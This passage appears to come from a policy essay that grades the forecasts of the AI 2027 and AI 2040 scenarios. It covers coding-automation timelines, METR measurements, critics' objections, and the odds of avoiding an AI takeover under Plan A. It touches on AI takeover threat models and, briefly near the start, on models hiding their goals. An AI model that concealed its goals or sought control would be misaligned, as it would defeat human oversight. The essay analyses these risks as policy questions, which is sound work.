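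The forecasting error that matters most for policy is probably the one about the gap between American companies. The committee's vote in *AI 2027* would matter much less if OpenBrain's rivals were at most two months behind. In a grade of 65 or 75 per cent, this is only one error among many, but it changes who has to agree to a slowdown.

The grades are good evidence that the project understands how quickly AI companies grow and what their products can do. They are much weaker evidence for the 72 per cent figure for Plan A, because a forecaster can be right about OpenAI's revenue and still be wrong about whether models will hide their goals or whether China will admit inspectors.

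### Dates that fall in two presidencies

A scenario that runs late can still be useful if everything in it is late by the same proportion. If events moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in companies' compute and staff to slow, and accounting for that slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

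By August they had three ways to forecast when AI would take over coding. They could extrapolate the length of the tasks models complete, the revenue of AI companies, or the speed-up AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer. But the methods are less independent than they look, because he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the update concedes that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views.

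The authors prefer the speed-up method. If programmers with AI finish in one month what would take two months without it, the speed-up is 2. Subtracting 1 gives the gain from using AI, which the authors assume will keep doubling at regular intervals. Kokotajlo thinks AI will be able to take over coding when the speed-up reaches about 20. He estimates that the speed-up is now 2 and that the gain doubles every five months, so growing from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 would take 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months.

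| Present speed-up | Doubling time | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2, the top of the range METR measured | 5 months | May 2029 |

All three starting points are defensible. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much their own product helps them. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Trump would still be president on the first two dates but not on the third.

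METR's latest measurements point to rapid progress, but slower than in *AI 2027*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

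On the *AI 2027* schedule, a model would be able to complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. At METR's rate, going from 27 hours to 120 would take about eight months, and reaching 80 per cent success at that length would take longer. This is only a rough guide to the delay, because the 27-hour and 120-hour figures come from different sets of tasks and companies may have better unreleased models.

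The forecasters disagree with one another and revise their own dates. When they finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, while his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would take over coding by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60 because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), first claimed to have a forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers, found them close to Lifland's and admitted that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

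The AI Futures Project gives a much wider range on the front page of *AI 2040*. It expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within 1 to 10 years. That would be between 2027 and 2036, during this presidential term or either of the next two. A government should probably plan around that range rather than a year in a title.

Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They estimate how soon AI could take over coding if nobody deliberately slowed it down. They leave out deliberate delays, of which Anthropic's delay to its next training run is a small example. If Congress passed a law like Plan C+ and the milestone then came two years later than forecast, the forecast would not have been wrong, but it would be hard to show that it had been right.

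### Objections to telling it as a story

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who critiqued *AI 2040* while the team was writing it, calls it an optimistic forecast. In his essay *Selective Optimism*, as Mowshowitz reports, he complains that readers can't tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. The year in the title is an example, since it is when people in the story begin handing control to AI. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz so would the authors, but someone who has only heard the title could easily think 2040 is the date they would choose.

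Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopes from the predictions. That is useful, but few people who hear about a 90-page scenario will read its supplements.

Ngo also suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can tell this kind of story properly without them, and that critics would attack the authors for leaving them out. A scenario without dates would be harder to grade, and the dates in *AI 2027* made its errors visible. Ngo's suggestion makes more sense for the 2030s, when the story's pace depends on how quickly researchers learn to align AI, which nobody can predict with any confidence.

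Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to scenarios more generally. The project quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He argues that a story fixes its assumptions in advance, so the reader has to argue inside the writer's framework, and that so much detail creates "a false sense of coherence". He compares the economics of *AI 2040* to "a highly leveraged bet" because it builds on a series of disputed assumptions and then recommends drastic action that depends on all of them.

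Economic growth is a good test of this complaint. In the scenario, American output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, compared with 3 per cent in a normal year. Krier thinks the scenario moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and in use almost everywhere. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts such growth is possible outside "science fantasy". The project replies that it has explained its reasoning in detail and that Krier doesn't engage with it. Mowshowitz thinks the forecast is too optimistic but that the plan would still work with much slower growth. He seems right about the inspections and the pause, which don't depend on a boom. But slower growth would leave less money to share with other countries, and Plan A relies on that money to persuade them to join.

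The authors also reply that a coherent scenario is very hard to write. They often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part of the plan, and had to give up one or the other. Writing a scenario exposes contradictions that can go unnoticed in a list of recommendations, which is an advantage. But this only partly answers Krier, because a consistent story can still start from a false assumption.

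Krier adds that people in AI safety grade their political predictions selectively. The February grades do focus heavily on revenue, compute and test scores. The August update is less selective, since it admits the mistake about China.

Marius Hobbhahn first thought that the plan in *AI 2040* needed too many unlikely things to go right. He later decided that the problem is hard and that the plan is the best available. Mowshowitz adds that every detailed account of the future contains unlikely events.

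A plan's chance of success depends on how much of it survives when a step fails. The five lucky breaks in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, at 70 per cent each, had a 17 per cent chance of all happening. If a fallback rescued half of the failures at each step, each step would succeed 85 per cent of the time and the whole plan 44 per cent. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is fairly robust to failed steps, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments did the rest badly.

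Lifland's 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A depends partly on what happens when the deal fails. The project puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Even if every deal that lasted prevented a takeover, those deals would account for only 52 of the 72 percentage points. To supply the other 20, at least 42 per cent of the failures would need to end without a takeover, compared with a 25 per cent chance of avoiding one under Plan D. That is believable if a few years of slowdown produce a lot of good safety research, or if an impaired deal still reduces the risk. It is much harder to believe if a collapse leaves both countries racing with far more chips than they had in 2029.

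In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests a use for *AI 2040* that doesn't require trusting its numbers. He describes it as a floor for judging other proposals. When a politician proposes banning datacentres or weakening safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. This works for comparing plans, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming at all.

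Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has that doubt. He finds Plan A naive but thinks every alternative is at least as naive if superintelligence is close, and he doesn't know whether it is. He proposes that sceptics and worried people agree in advance on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear by a certain date. Both sides could accept this because each expects to be proved right.

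Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines almost without pausing. Congress could write the triggers into law, which would be harder to ignore than a promise. But unemployment would be a late sign of an intelligence explosion, so the speed of AI research would be a better trigger.
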